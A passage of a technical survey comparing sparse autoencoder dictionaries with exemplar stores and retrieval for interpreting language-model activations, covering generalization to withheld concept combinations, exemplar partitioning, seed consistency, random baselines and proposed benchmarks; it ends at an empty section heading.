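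A plausible explanation is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret word because it left a trace in every training activation but was never part of a correct answer. A store can fail in a similar way. If all its activations come from a model with a secret word, their average includes the word's direction, and subtracting that average from a query removes the evidence of the word. Subtracting the original model's average instead would avoid this problem, just as training the oracle on the original model produced the highest score.

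## Do dictionaries handle combinations absent from training?

A dictionary of reusable parts should detect two familiar concepts the first time they occur together. Psychologists test people similarly, using items outside the training range or pairings left out of training, such as the red circle in the partial-exposure test. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for dictionaries. They used artificial activations, so they knew the true concepts and could control which ones occurred together.

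### The withheld combinations

Each artificial activation is a weighted sum of a few concept directions, usually ten, from a set of 50 to 10,000. The directions are random and outnumber the dimensions, and the strength of each active concept varies uniformly between 0 and 1. In training, concept 1 occurs only with concepts from the first half of the list, though concepts from the second half also occur without it. At test, concept 1 is always active and all the other active concepts come from the second half. The task is to say whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

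Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared a linear probe, several kinds of SAE, sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the same activations, and sparse coding with the true dictionary. They fitted the same kind of classifier to each method's output on combinations seen in training, then tested each classifier on the withheld combinations.

Their sparse coding method, FISTA, is a faster version of a simple procedure. It starts with every coefficient at zero and repeats the step

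z ← S(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

where x is the activation, D is the dictionary and η is a small step size. The part in brackets after Dᵀ is what the current coefficients fail to reconstruct. Each step raises the coefficients of atoms that match this remainder. S then shrinks every coefficient slightly and sets the smallest to zero. Once one atom accounts for part of the activation, overlapping atoms get less credit for that part. An SAE's one-pass encoder cannot make this correction.

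With the true dictionary, sparse coding was right about 97% of the time on the withheld combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. The activations therefore contained the information needed. With a learned dictionary, sparse coding scored 92% against the probe's 83% for up to about 500 concepts, or 1,000 according to the paper's conclusion, but fell behind the probe beyond that. The SAEs' coefficients were no more useful than the raw activations at any size.

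### Why a fixed encoder can fail

A small example shows how an encoder can be perfect in training and still fail on a new combination. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used the earlier three-concept split, which withholds the pair 1–3, with only two dimensions. Suppose the directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ have length 1 and are 120° apart. They then sum to zero, so any encoder row's inner products with them also sum to zero.

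To read concept 1 correctly in every pair, the encoder row would need inner products of 1, 0 and 0 with the three directions. These add up to 1, so no such row exists. But a row with inner products of 1, 0 and −1 does exist, and it works on both training pairs because ReLU turns negative results into zero:

| Activation | True strength of concept 1 | Encoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ + f₂ | 1 | 1 |
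| f₂ + f₃ | 0 | 0 |
| f₁ + f₃ (withheld) | 1 | 0 |

If the strengths vary uniformly, a threshold of 0.5 on this output correctly classifies every training activation but only 62.5% of the withheld ones, and every error is a failure to detect concept 1. A linear probe can fail in the same way. Sparse coding with the true directions and non-negative coefficients gives the right answer, because f₁ + f₃ is the only way to build the withheld activation from at most two of those directions.

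O'Neill and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version of this limit. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best coefficients an SAE's encoder can produce and the best that unrestricted sparse coding can find. "Amortisation" means training a function once to replace a separate calculation for every activation. They show that the gap cannot be zero when at least two concepts can be active at once and there are more concepts than dimensions, even if compressed sensing guarantees that the right coefficients can be found. The encoder's outputs before ReLU vary in only as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, which is too few to give the right coefficients for every sparse combination.

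The theorem applies to encoders with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears if the encoder is expressive enough and training makes full use of it. But a more expressive encoder does not necessarily handle new combinations. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-concept example, the SAE recovered the training pairs almost perfectly but failed completely on the withheld pair. It represented every activation from that pair with concepts from one of the training pairs, as a store of combinations would.

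### The encoder or the atoms

More data did not solve the problem for SAEs. With 100 concepts, Barin-Pacela and colleagues increased the training set from 100 activations to 100,000 and measured how well each method's coefficients correlated with the true strengths, where 1 is perfect. For learned sparse coding, the correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 by 1,000 activations, and accuracy on withheld combinations reached 88%, compared with 68% for the probe. For two kinds of SAE, the correlation levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, and for a third it fell below 0.1 as the training set grew.

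They then kept each SAE's atoms but replaced its encoder with sparse coding, which should have raised the correlation substantially if the encoder were the main problem. In most cases the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while sparse coding that had learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95. The SAEs' atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and no method of choosing among them could correct for this. With 5,000 concepts, one SAE used about 120 atoms to represent each activation, and only about one of them was correct.

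Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is learning the dictionary rather than choosing the atoms, but the results in their appendix are more mixed. There, the replacement consistently improved on the original SAEs, especially on withheld combinations. With 5,000 concepts and a better-chosen sparsity penalty, it raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs.

The top-k SAE is also an exception. With 100 concepts, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and sparse coding with those atoms reached a correlation of 0.87 on withheld combinations. But only about half the atoms its own encoder chose were correct, so the encoder does seem to matter once the atoms are good.

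This is the paper's closest agreement with O'Neill and Klindt, who tested encoders given the true dictionary. In their small experiments, with 16 concepts in eight dimensions, an encoder with an extra layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and solving for each activation's coefficients separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the dictionary, sparse coding found better atoms and better coefficients than the SAE. Both papers therefore show problems with the encoder and the atoms. Their emphasis differs because an encoder's errors are easiest to see when the atoms are right. The papers are not independent, since Klindt is an author of both, and only the later one withheld combinations from training.

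A lack of data may partly explain why learned sparse coding fails with many concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the training set at 5,000 activations as the number of concepts grew. With ten concepts active in each activation, each concept appears in about 100 training activations if there are 500 concepts, but in only five if there are 10,000. At 10,000 concepts, the training set has half as many activations as concepts, whereas Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary had 2,500 activations per atom. The experiment with more data covered only 100 concepts, so it doesn't show whether more data would help either method recover at the larger sizes.

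### Real activations

No one knows the true dictionary of a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare how well text could be classified from each method's output. On the eight datasets mentioned earlier, where SAEs did no better than a probe on the raw activations, sparse coding with a learned dictionary did slightly better than both. It averaged 95.79% on Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 atoms, and 92.38% on Pythia-70M, beating the probe by 0.17 percentage points on each model. On Gemma, it beat the SAE on all eight datasets, by an average of 1.16 points, and the probe on six.

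The order matches the artificial experiments, but the lead over the probe is small, and the test texts came from the same datasets as the training texts. According to the paper, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of natural-language concepts from training. These results show that sparse coding is practical on a real model, but not whether it handles new combinations.

Two other projects have tested withheld combinations on real representations, using training data labelled with the concepts present. In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) studied the vectors that the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 computes from a prompt. They wrote about 1,500 prompts from a list of attributes and gave each attribute its own block of ten numbers, which was zero whenever the prompt lacked that attribute.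 Training learned one set of values per attribute and a decoder that turned the blocks back into the prompt's vector. They then changed brown hair to blond in scenes for which no training prompt had paired blond hair with blue eyes. All of the more than 50 resulting images they inspected had the right hair colour, though other details sometimes changed too.

El Harzli and colleagues acknowledge that hair colour may be an easy case. Subtracting the average vector for brown-hair prompts from the average for blond-hair prompts might have worked as well, but they did not try it. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar success with representations built from fillers and roles, such as a word and its position in a structure. Parts learned from some filler–role combinations generalized to new ones. Both results suggest that real representations can be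 additive enough for parts to recombine, but they do not show that an SAE would find those parts without supervision.

### Changing the kind of text

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs on a less controlled kind of novelty. They chose the atoms of a Gemma 2 9B dictionary that best separated two classes of text, fitted a classifier to those atoms' coefficients, and compared it with a classifier fitted to the raw activations. They trained both on ordinary examples and tested them on eight altered test sets. They changed the language in three sets, altered names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three, and used deliberately difficult versions of standard language tests for the last two. The SAE classifiers often generalized worse than the classifiers trained on raw activations.

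In one task, a single atom detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the atom responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. Removing atoms that seemed irrelevant to the task improved the classifier by only 0.024, so misleading extra atoms were not the main problem. The atom represented something like "living room, in English". Unlike the multilingual "Byzantine Empire" atom described earlier, it did not separate the concept from the language.

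This combination was not strictly withheld, because although the classifier's training examples were all in English, the dictionary's training text may have included French passages about living rooms. If it did, the failure is more worrying, since the data needed to separate the concept from the language was available.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues replied that such failures are a predictable result of a fixed encoder and are not evidence against superposition or sparse coding. Their own experiments suggest that the encoder is only part of the explanation. Sparse coding cannot find a general living-room concept if the dictionary has an atom only for the English phrase.

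### Adding an adjective

Even familiar combinations can change which atoms are active. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a dictionary of parts should describe it with the atoms for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". To test this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) wrote 200 series of short sentences with up to five adjectives before a noun. They recorded which atoms were active on the noun in each sentence.

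Adding adjectives to a noun typically deactivated 20% to 60% of the atoms that were active on the noun alone, and adding more adjectives deactivated more of them. This held for several types of SAE and for language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Top-k SAEs were bound to fail this test, because their number of active atoms is fixed and any new atom has to displace an old one, but the other types had no such limit. On artificial data built from independent concepts, SAEs with enough atoms mostly kept the atoms of both concepts active, so the method can work when activations are simple sums.

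The usual explanations, interference and absorption, both seem insufficient. In interference, the adjective's direction overlaps with an atom's and pushes the atom's coefficient below the threshold. Bolik and colleagues argue that this effect is too weak to account for losses this large. In absorption, a specific atom replaces a general one, as an atom for "yellow tools" might replace one for "tools". But they found similar losses in SAEs designed to reduce absorption.

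The number of lost atoms may exaggerate how much the dictionary's description changes, because an atom that drops from barely active to zero counts the same as one that was strongly active. On the noun itself, about 80% of the lost atoms that had been active in earlier layers were close to the threshold, not strongly suppressed. The language model may also process a noun differently after an adjective, in which case a faithful dictionary should reflect the change. Still, the experiment shows that the atoms for a phrase don't necessarily include the atoms for its parts.

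Bolik and colleagues also compared the atoms with human judgments from classic experiments by Rosch and others. If atoms worked like the attributes that Rosch and Mervis counted, "robin" should share more atoms with "bird" than "penguin" does. In most categories, the overlap barely correlated with people's judgments of how typical each member was. Similarity between the original activations did not reliably match these judgments either, so the mismatch may come from the language model rather than the dictionary.

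### The missing comparison with retrieval

None of these studies tested nearest-neighbour retrieval on withheld combinations. Kantamneni and colleagues came closest. Their standard tests included a classifier that finds the most similar labelled activations, but their tests on altered text compared SAEs only with logistic regression on the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used a suitable train-test split but did not test a retrieval method.

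Copying labels from the nearest stored activations would probably work badly on that split. A stored activation that contains concept 1 shares only that concept with a test item, while one without it can share several of the other nine, so the nearest neighbours would often lack concept 1.

A searcher can do better by averaging the stored activations in which concept 1 is strong and subtracting the average of those in which it is present but weak. Both groups have the same kinds of partners, so the partners cancel and the difference points along f₁. With 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, as in the experiment with more data, the nine partners would then add an error of about 0.25 to the estimate of concept 1's strength. If the directions are random, accuracy would be roughly 80%, compared with 68% for the probe and 88% for learned sparse coding. This estimate assumes that the searcher knows how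 strong concept 1 is in each stored activation. Learned sparse coding finds its atoms without that information and needs labels only for the final classifier.

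## Does training improve on directions taken from the data?

The searchers described so far build one direction at a time, for one activation or one named concept. A whole dictionary can also be built directly from the data, using stored activations or their averages as its atoms. If such a dictionary did as well as a trained one of the same size, training would add little beyond choosing examples.

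Image-recognition researchers made this comparison long before anyone trained SAEs on language models. Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated learning a dictionary's atoms from encoding, which turns an input into coefficients. They used several training methods to make dictionaries of 1,600 atoms for small patches of colour photographs, and paired each dictionary with several encoders. A classifier then used the coefficients to sort the photographs into ten categories.

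The classifier was 79.1% accurate when the atoms were patches sampled at random from the training images and the encoder only subtracted a fixed threshold from each inner product. Using sparse coding both to train the dictionary and to encode gave 78.8%, and the best result from any trained dictionary of that size was 80.1%. The choice of encoder made more difference than training. In cross-validation, one trained dictionary scored 71.4% with its own encoder, which allows only one active atom, and 78.9% with the threshold encoder. Taking atoms from the data did help, since sampled patches scored 78.1% with the threshold encoder and random noise scored 73.2%.

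Coates and Ng concluded that the atoms only have to cover the space well enough that any input has a few nearby. They expected training to matter more for small dictionaries. Each of their image patches had only 108 numbers, so 1,600 samples covered the space far more densely than stored examples could cover a language model's activation space. Their classifier also combined thousands of coefficients using labelled images, so no single atom had to correspond to a concept. Interpretability has a stricter requirement because researchers read atoms one at a time.

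### Exemplar partitioning

Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, builds a dictionary for a language model without training one. A sample of activations first fixes a centre μ, which is close to their average. Every activation a is then centred and scaled to length 1:

φ(a) = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

The first activation starts a region. Each later activation joins the region whose first activation is nearest to it, if the cosine distance between the two (one minus their cosine similarity) is within a threshold. Otherwise it starts a new region. Building stops when a batch of 16,384 activations adds no new regions. Each region stores its first activation, the average of its members and the number of members.

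The threshold is a percentile of the distances between pairs of sampled activations. At the first percentile, an activation joins a region only if it is closer to the founder than about 99% of random pairs are to each other. A lower percentile gives more and smaller regions.

Each region stays centred on its founder. Rumbelow found that regions centred on a running average tended to drift towards the average of all the data and take in most of the activations. Like SUSTAIN's clusters, the regions depend on the order of arrival. On a line with a threshold of 2, the numbers 1, 2 and 4 arriving in that order produce two regions, because 4 is too far from the founder at 1. If 2 arrives first, they produce only one, because 1 and 4 are both within the threshold.

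### Averages against founders

Each region has both a founder (an exemplar) and an average (a prototype), so Rumbelow could compare the two within one store. The test was concept detection on AxBench, using layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A text's score for a region was the highest cosine similarity between any of the text's token activations and the region's founder or average, depending on which was being tested. For each of the 500 concepts, Rumbelow tried every region on 144 labelled texts, kept the region with the highest AUROC, and tested it on 72 new texts.

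| Percentile | Regions | AUROC with averages | AUROC with founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 226 | 0.889 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 686 | 0.919 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 2,037 | 0.915 | 0.842 |
| 1 | 5,796 | 0.937 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 18,674 | 0.930 | 0.914 |

The averages did better than the founders at every setting. At the best setting, regions have a mean of about 600 members, and averaging them cancels much of the noise that a single founder keeps. This is not evidence against Nosofsky's exemplar model, because the test compares an average with a single example, while that model would add up a text's similarities to all the members.

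An SAE with 16,384 atoms scored 0.911 when the same procedure chose its atoms. The best set of region averages scored higher, although Rumbelow built the regions from 3.6 million activations and the SAE was trained on about 4 billion. The 18,674 founders, each a single activation from a real text, matched the SAE's score with a similar number of candidates.

The scoring may have favoured the regions. An SAE's coefficient is zero for every text on which its atom is inactive, so those texts all tie, while cosine similarity still ranks them. Rumbelow also did not test random directions, which would show how well the best of several thousand candidates would score by chance. The founders' scores are hard to explain because they fell as the number of regions grew, then jumped at the finest setting.

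Much of the performance here also depends on the labelled texts, because they determine which region is chosen. A difference of averages calculated from the same texts scored 0.946, so a researcher who has the labels needs neither dictionary for this task. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.931. The SAE atom whose automatic label had defined the concept, chosen without labelled texts, scored 0.755. Rumbelow reports no equivalent score for regions.

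A second experiment built its list of candidates without labels. Rumbelow made a separate dictionary for each of 21 secret-word models, using only the two formatting tokens that open the model's turn in 500 transcripts of the guessing game. Rumbelow then ran the original model on the same transcripts and listed the regions that only the fine-tuned model's activations had entered. In 17 of the 21 models, at least one of these regions had the secret word among the four vocabulary tokens closest to its average. But picking that region from the list requires knowing the secret word. When Rumbelow considered only the two regions that the fine-tuned model's activations had entered most disproportionately, the word appeared in 13 models.

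### What the regions miss

Exemplar partitioning does much worse than trained SAEs at rebuilding activations. With 203 regions at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, it explained 53% of the variance using the regions' averages and 50% using their founders. The SAEs that Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained on the same layer in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained 85%. But those SAEs rebuilt each activation from about 160 of 73,728 atoms, while Rumbelow used one region out of 203, so the gap reflects dictionary size and the number of active atoms as well as training.

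The same 203 regions worked poorly for editing facts. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a researcher can change one attribute of something and leave the rest alone, for example by making a model place Paris in Japan while its people still speak French. The overall score is the average of a score for changing the target attribute and a score for preserving the others. An edit that did nothing would get 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, or about 0.5 overall. Rumbelow's region averages got 0.06 and 0.49, or 0.28 overall, which is worse than making no edit.

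Classification suffered less. Rumbelow trained classifiers on the share of a text's tokens that fell into each region. With 20,295 regions, they reached 90.5% of the accuracy of classifiers trained on the full activations, up from 82% with 203 regions. The full activations gave 95.9% accuracy and guessing would give 50%, so the finest regions kept about four-fifths of the full classifiers' advantage over guessing, and the coarsest kept about three-fifths.

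Few regions match SAE atoms. Rumbelow compared the highest-scoring tokens, up to 100, for each region and each atom. At the best setting for this test, about one region in five shared more than half of its top tokens with some atom. Finer dictionaries matched more atoms, but even 20,295 regions matched only 6.7% of the atoms. Rumbelow cautions that low overlap does not show that either method misses concepts the other finds.

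The most informative failure comes from a small experiment with colour words. Rumbelow wrote 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number, a background colour in brackets and a different final colour, and collected the activation at the last token. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour, and a finer one gave six, one for each ordered pair. No setting gave a single region for all prompts with a blue background. When yellow appeared only as a background colour, it never got its own region, but it split the red and blue regions in two.

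Regions multiply in this way because each one groups activations that are similar overall, and the final colour has the most influence on that similarity. The same problem explains the earlier count of 19 atoms against 200 combinations. The background colour was still partly recoverable. With three regions, the nearest one always matched the final colour and the second nearest matched the background. A researcher could also subtract the average for "(yellow) red" from the average for "(blue) red", which would cancel the final colour and leave the difference between the backgrounds. Rumbelow leaves comparisons between neighbouring regions to future work.

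### Combined atoms in trained dictionaries

Rumbelow did not train an SAE on the colour prompts, and an SAE might not have isolated the background colour either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, because it could then describe a blue square with one active atom instead of two. The same incentive to use fewer active atoms made the earlier three-concept dictionary copy its stored examples, and it gets stronger as a dictionary gains room for more combinations.

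To see whether real SAEs do this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of a first one. Many atoms were combinations. For example, an atom for "Einstein" split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These parts resembled the atoms of smaller SAEs.

Leask and colleagues also moved atoms between SAEs of different sizes, trained on GPT-2 Small. Some atoms from a larger SAE improved a smaller one's reconstructions when added to it, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Most of these atoms had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller dictionary. Because small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones contain combinations, Leask and colleagues doubt that any size gives a complete list of basic parts. They advise researchers to choose the size that suits the task.

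The "Einstein" result also partly supports the defenders of dictionaries, because the atom's direction still contained the parts and more training could find them. Many atoms also persist when the dictionary size changes, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found with text embeddings.

### Different seeds, different atoms

If training recovers parts that are really in the activations, the outcome should not depend much on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting values. They paired the atoms of two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder's rows and once using the atoms themselves. They counted an atom as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

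Two SAEs with about 32,000 atoms each, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, had 42% of their atoms in common. Two SAEs with about 131,000 atoms each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the atoms in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. SAEs with more atoms overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap.

Many of the unshared atoms were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but it had no close match in the other run. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way among several to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Their results still show that training finds something in the data, because two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions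 almost never have a cosine of 0.7.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) present evidence on the other side in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, arguing that inconsistency is largely a matter of design. With suitable choices, top-k SAEs trained on a language model's activations reached an average cosine of 0.80 between matched atoms from different runs. Atoms that matched well also tended to have similar explanations. This result does not directly contradict Paulo and Belrose, who reported the share of atoms above 0.7 rather than an average. But the two papers do disagree about design, since Paulo and Belrose found top-k SAEs less consistent than those with the older sparsity penalty.

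Song and colleagues use the uniqueness theorems described earlier to argue for top-k SAEs, claiming that training pushes these SAEs towards meeting the theorems' conditions. They tested this on artificial data with 16 concepts in eight dimensions and three concepts active at a time. The top-k SAE's atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

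Korznikov and colleagues obtained a similar result at a larger scale, with 3,200 concepts in 100 dimensions. When all the concepts were equally common, a top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them, and three other designs recovered almost none. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the top-k SAE recovered 43% and the others 7 to 9%. Nearly all the concepts recovered in this second case were among the most common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in that case, so this measure did not reflect the difference in recovery.

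A dictionary can be consistent from run to run without containing parts. Averages of neighbouring activations can also recur between runs, even though the colour experiment shows that they mix several parts. Rumbelow rebuilt each of three dictionaries with the activations in five different orders and matched the region averages between runs. The average cosine was between 0.70 and 0.73, and in the most stable fifth of regions it was 0.80 to 0.83. These figures come from different models and dictionary sizes than Song and colleagues', so they can't be used to rank the methods.

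Rumbelow could also predict which regions would recur, from a single build, using the statistic

D = log₁₀(n · c²)

where n is the number of members and c is the length of the average of their scaled activations, which is 1 if they all point the same way. A region with 100 members and c = 0.8 has D ≈ 1.8, and one with five members and c = 0.9 has D ≈ 0.6. Regions with many members in close agreement were the most stable.

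### Rare atoms and rewording

People train wide dictionaries in large part to capture rare concepts, but rare atoms also often turn off when a text is paraphrased. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained top-k SAEs of three widths on GPT-2 and measured how often an atom that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. Rare atoms stayed active 64.5% of the time on average when k was 32, 59.1% when it was 64 and 49.7% when it was 128, and the width of the dictionary made little difference. Common atoms stayed active in more than 95% of cases.

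This happens because, with a larger k, the lowest-scoring atoms that the top-k rule keeps have scores very close to those of the highest-scoring atoms it drops, so a small change in wording can swap them. Reconstruction improves over the same range of k, so a researcher who chooses k by reconstruction alone will tend to make the rare atoms less reliable.

Huang and colleagues reduced the problem by training on pairs of paraphrases and penalizing the SAE when an atom active on the original text ranked below its competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the figure for rare atoms by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction. Sampling atoms from a store cannot make this kind of adjustment, although the paraphrases also supply information about which differences to ignore. Some rare atoms may represent a particular wording, and those should switch off when the wording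 changes.

### Atoms made of data points

Training and sampling can be combined. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained dictionaries whose atoms had to be mixtures of data points:

dⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ aᵢ

Each aᵢ is a data point, and each atom's weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. An atom with all its weight on one point is an exemplar, and one with equal weight on every point in a cluster is a prototype. Training sets the weights, and the encoder can be the same as in any ordinary SAE.

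Fel and colleagues developed the method for models that process images, where ordinary SAEs were unstable. When top-k SAEs were trained on one such model, DINOv2, with different seeds, matched atoms had an average cosine of about 0.5. They say this means roughly half the concepts remain and half are new, but the average would be the same if every atom had a cosine of 0.5 with its match. Restricting atoms to mixtures of activations made the dictionaries about as stable as those from older methods such as matrix factorization. A relaxed version, which lets atoms move slightly outside the range of possible mixtures, also reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did.

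A good dictionary can therefore consist almost entirely of weighted averages of examples. This weakens the claim that training finds directions far from anything in the data, at least for image models. Training may still be a good way to choose the weights. Since the weights cannot be negative, a mixture cannot subtract one activation from another. An atom for a blue background would have to average over many final colours, until they contributed only a constant that the dictionary's offset could remove.

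### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of its performance an SAE keeps when part of the SAE stays random. They trained three restricted versions on 500 million tokens. The first kept the atoms fixed at random directions. The second let each atom move but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third kept the encoder's rows fixed at random values and trained the atoms. The table shows results for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The middle column is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the single best atom for each concept.

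| Version | Explained variance | Classification with one atom | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Labels for atoms kept near random directions were also about as accurate as those for fully trained atoms (0.88 versus 0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs.

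The trained SAEs usually beat the baselines. Over three layers in two models, they did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. No single baseline matched them on every test. The editing results mean little at two of the three layers, because even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, hardly better than an edit that does nothing.

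The baselines are only partly random, because half of the network still learns in each one. When the atoms are fixed, the encoder can still learn to detect concepts, and both the classifiers and the labels depend on the encoder's output. Atoms kept near random directions can also move partway toward a concept's direction. In 2,304 dimensions, an atom can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with a concept's direction. That 0.6 is about 29 times the typical cosine between two random directions.

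Even if two such atoms from runs with different seeds lean as far as they can towards the same concept, the cosine between them is only about 0.36. That is too low for them to count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule, yet fully trained SAEs share 30% to 42% of their atoms between seeds. Ordinary training must therefore move many atoms far from where they started, to directions that depend on the data.

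Coates and Ng used image patches as atoms, but none of these baselines uses real activations that way. Korznikov and colleagues came closest by drawing the fixed atoms at random from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. This raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 (the figure in the table) and classification accuracy from 0.67 to 0.69.

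## Tests that would separate a dictionary from a store

Most comparisons so far gave the dictionary and the store different data, different readers or different tasks, so a gap in their scores could have several causes. Psychologists distinguished prototype from exemplar models by choosing test items for which the models make different predictions, and researchers could do the same with activations. The six tests in this section are proposals, although some studies have carried out parts of them.

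### Rules for a fair comparison

The dictionary and the store should come from the same activations. A researcher who adds documents to one, as Balasubramanian and Feizi added legal texts to HARP's store, should add them to the other. The same language model should interpret both, using the same kind of evidence. For the store, that evidence is the passages around the retrieved entries, and for the dictionary, it is the passages on which each atom is most active.

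Each test also has to specify how strong the retrieval may be, from returning the nearest item up to running new text through the model. Reporting results for weaker retrieval as well would show how strong retrieval must be to match the dictionary.

A direction can track a concept without affecting the model's behaviour, so every test needs a causal check. Each method except the activation oracle supplies a direction for the concept it reports. The researcher predicts how adding or removing that direction will change the model's output, then tests all the directions, along with random ones, at the same lengths. For the oracle, the researcher adds a known concept direction to the activation and checks whether the oracle's answer changes as it should.

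Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, show why correlation is not enough. They studied vision models using pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as whether a bird's belly is plain or striped. Larger dictionaries had atoms that matched people's annotations better, but these atoms tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed. The researchers also subtracted the matching score of an untrained SAE, because a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a match by chance.

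Small differences in score have to be checked with repeated runs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE benchmarks, five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. On RAVEL, the fact-editing benchmark, two single runs had to differ by 0.075 in the score for changing the target attribute before the difference was reliable, but by only 0.004 in the overall score. Two other tests, which measure how removing atoms affects classifiers, sometimes gave an SAE lower scores the longer it trained, and Chanin advises against using them. Training results also vary. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds share only some of their atoms, so each test needs several dictionaries.

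### Benchmarks with known answers

Scoring a dictionary is easiest when the researcher knows the true concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 concept directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 concepts active at a time. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to trees. A child concept can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time.

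They score each atom as a detector of its best-matching concept using F1, which combines the share of the atom's activations that are correct with the share of the concept's occurrences it detects. The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained with labels reached 0.974. The SAEs that explained the most variance, which pick atoms one at a time much as HARP picks directions, recovered the concepts poorly. Explained variance is therefore a bad measure of recovery, as Korznikov and colleagues also found.

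Researchers could run two of the proposed tests on the trees with few changes. They could build the store and the dictionary from activations in which siblings never occur together, then allow siblings to co-occur, which would produce the withheld combinations. Lifting the rule about parents would make some concepts appear alone for the first time. These activations have no text, but both methods could use a list of the active concepts instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, since its concepts are linear by design. A method that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model, but success doesn't guarantee that a method will.

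Known answers are harder to get from real models. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on the two names and their order. For each name, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activations on sentences where that name is the answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. They did the same for the repeated name and the order, which gave them a labelled dictionary to compare SAEs against.

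They tested whether the model could complete the sentences from a dictionary's reconstructions, whether it got worse without the reconstructed part, and whether editing an attribute changed the output as expected. Some SAEs trained on these sentences edited the attributes about as well as the yardstick, which consists of differences of averages. A searcher with labelled sentences could build that yardstick from a store, so the task already has a strong retrieval competitor as well as a causal check. A researcher could add withheld combinations by leaving out every sentence in which John gives something to Mary.

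### Withheld combinations

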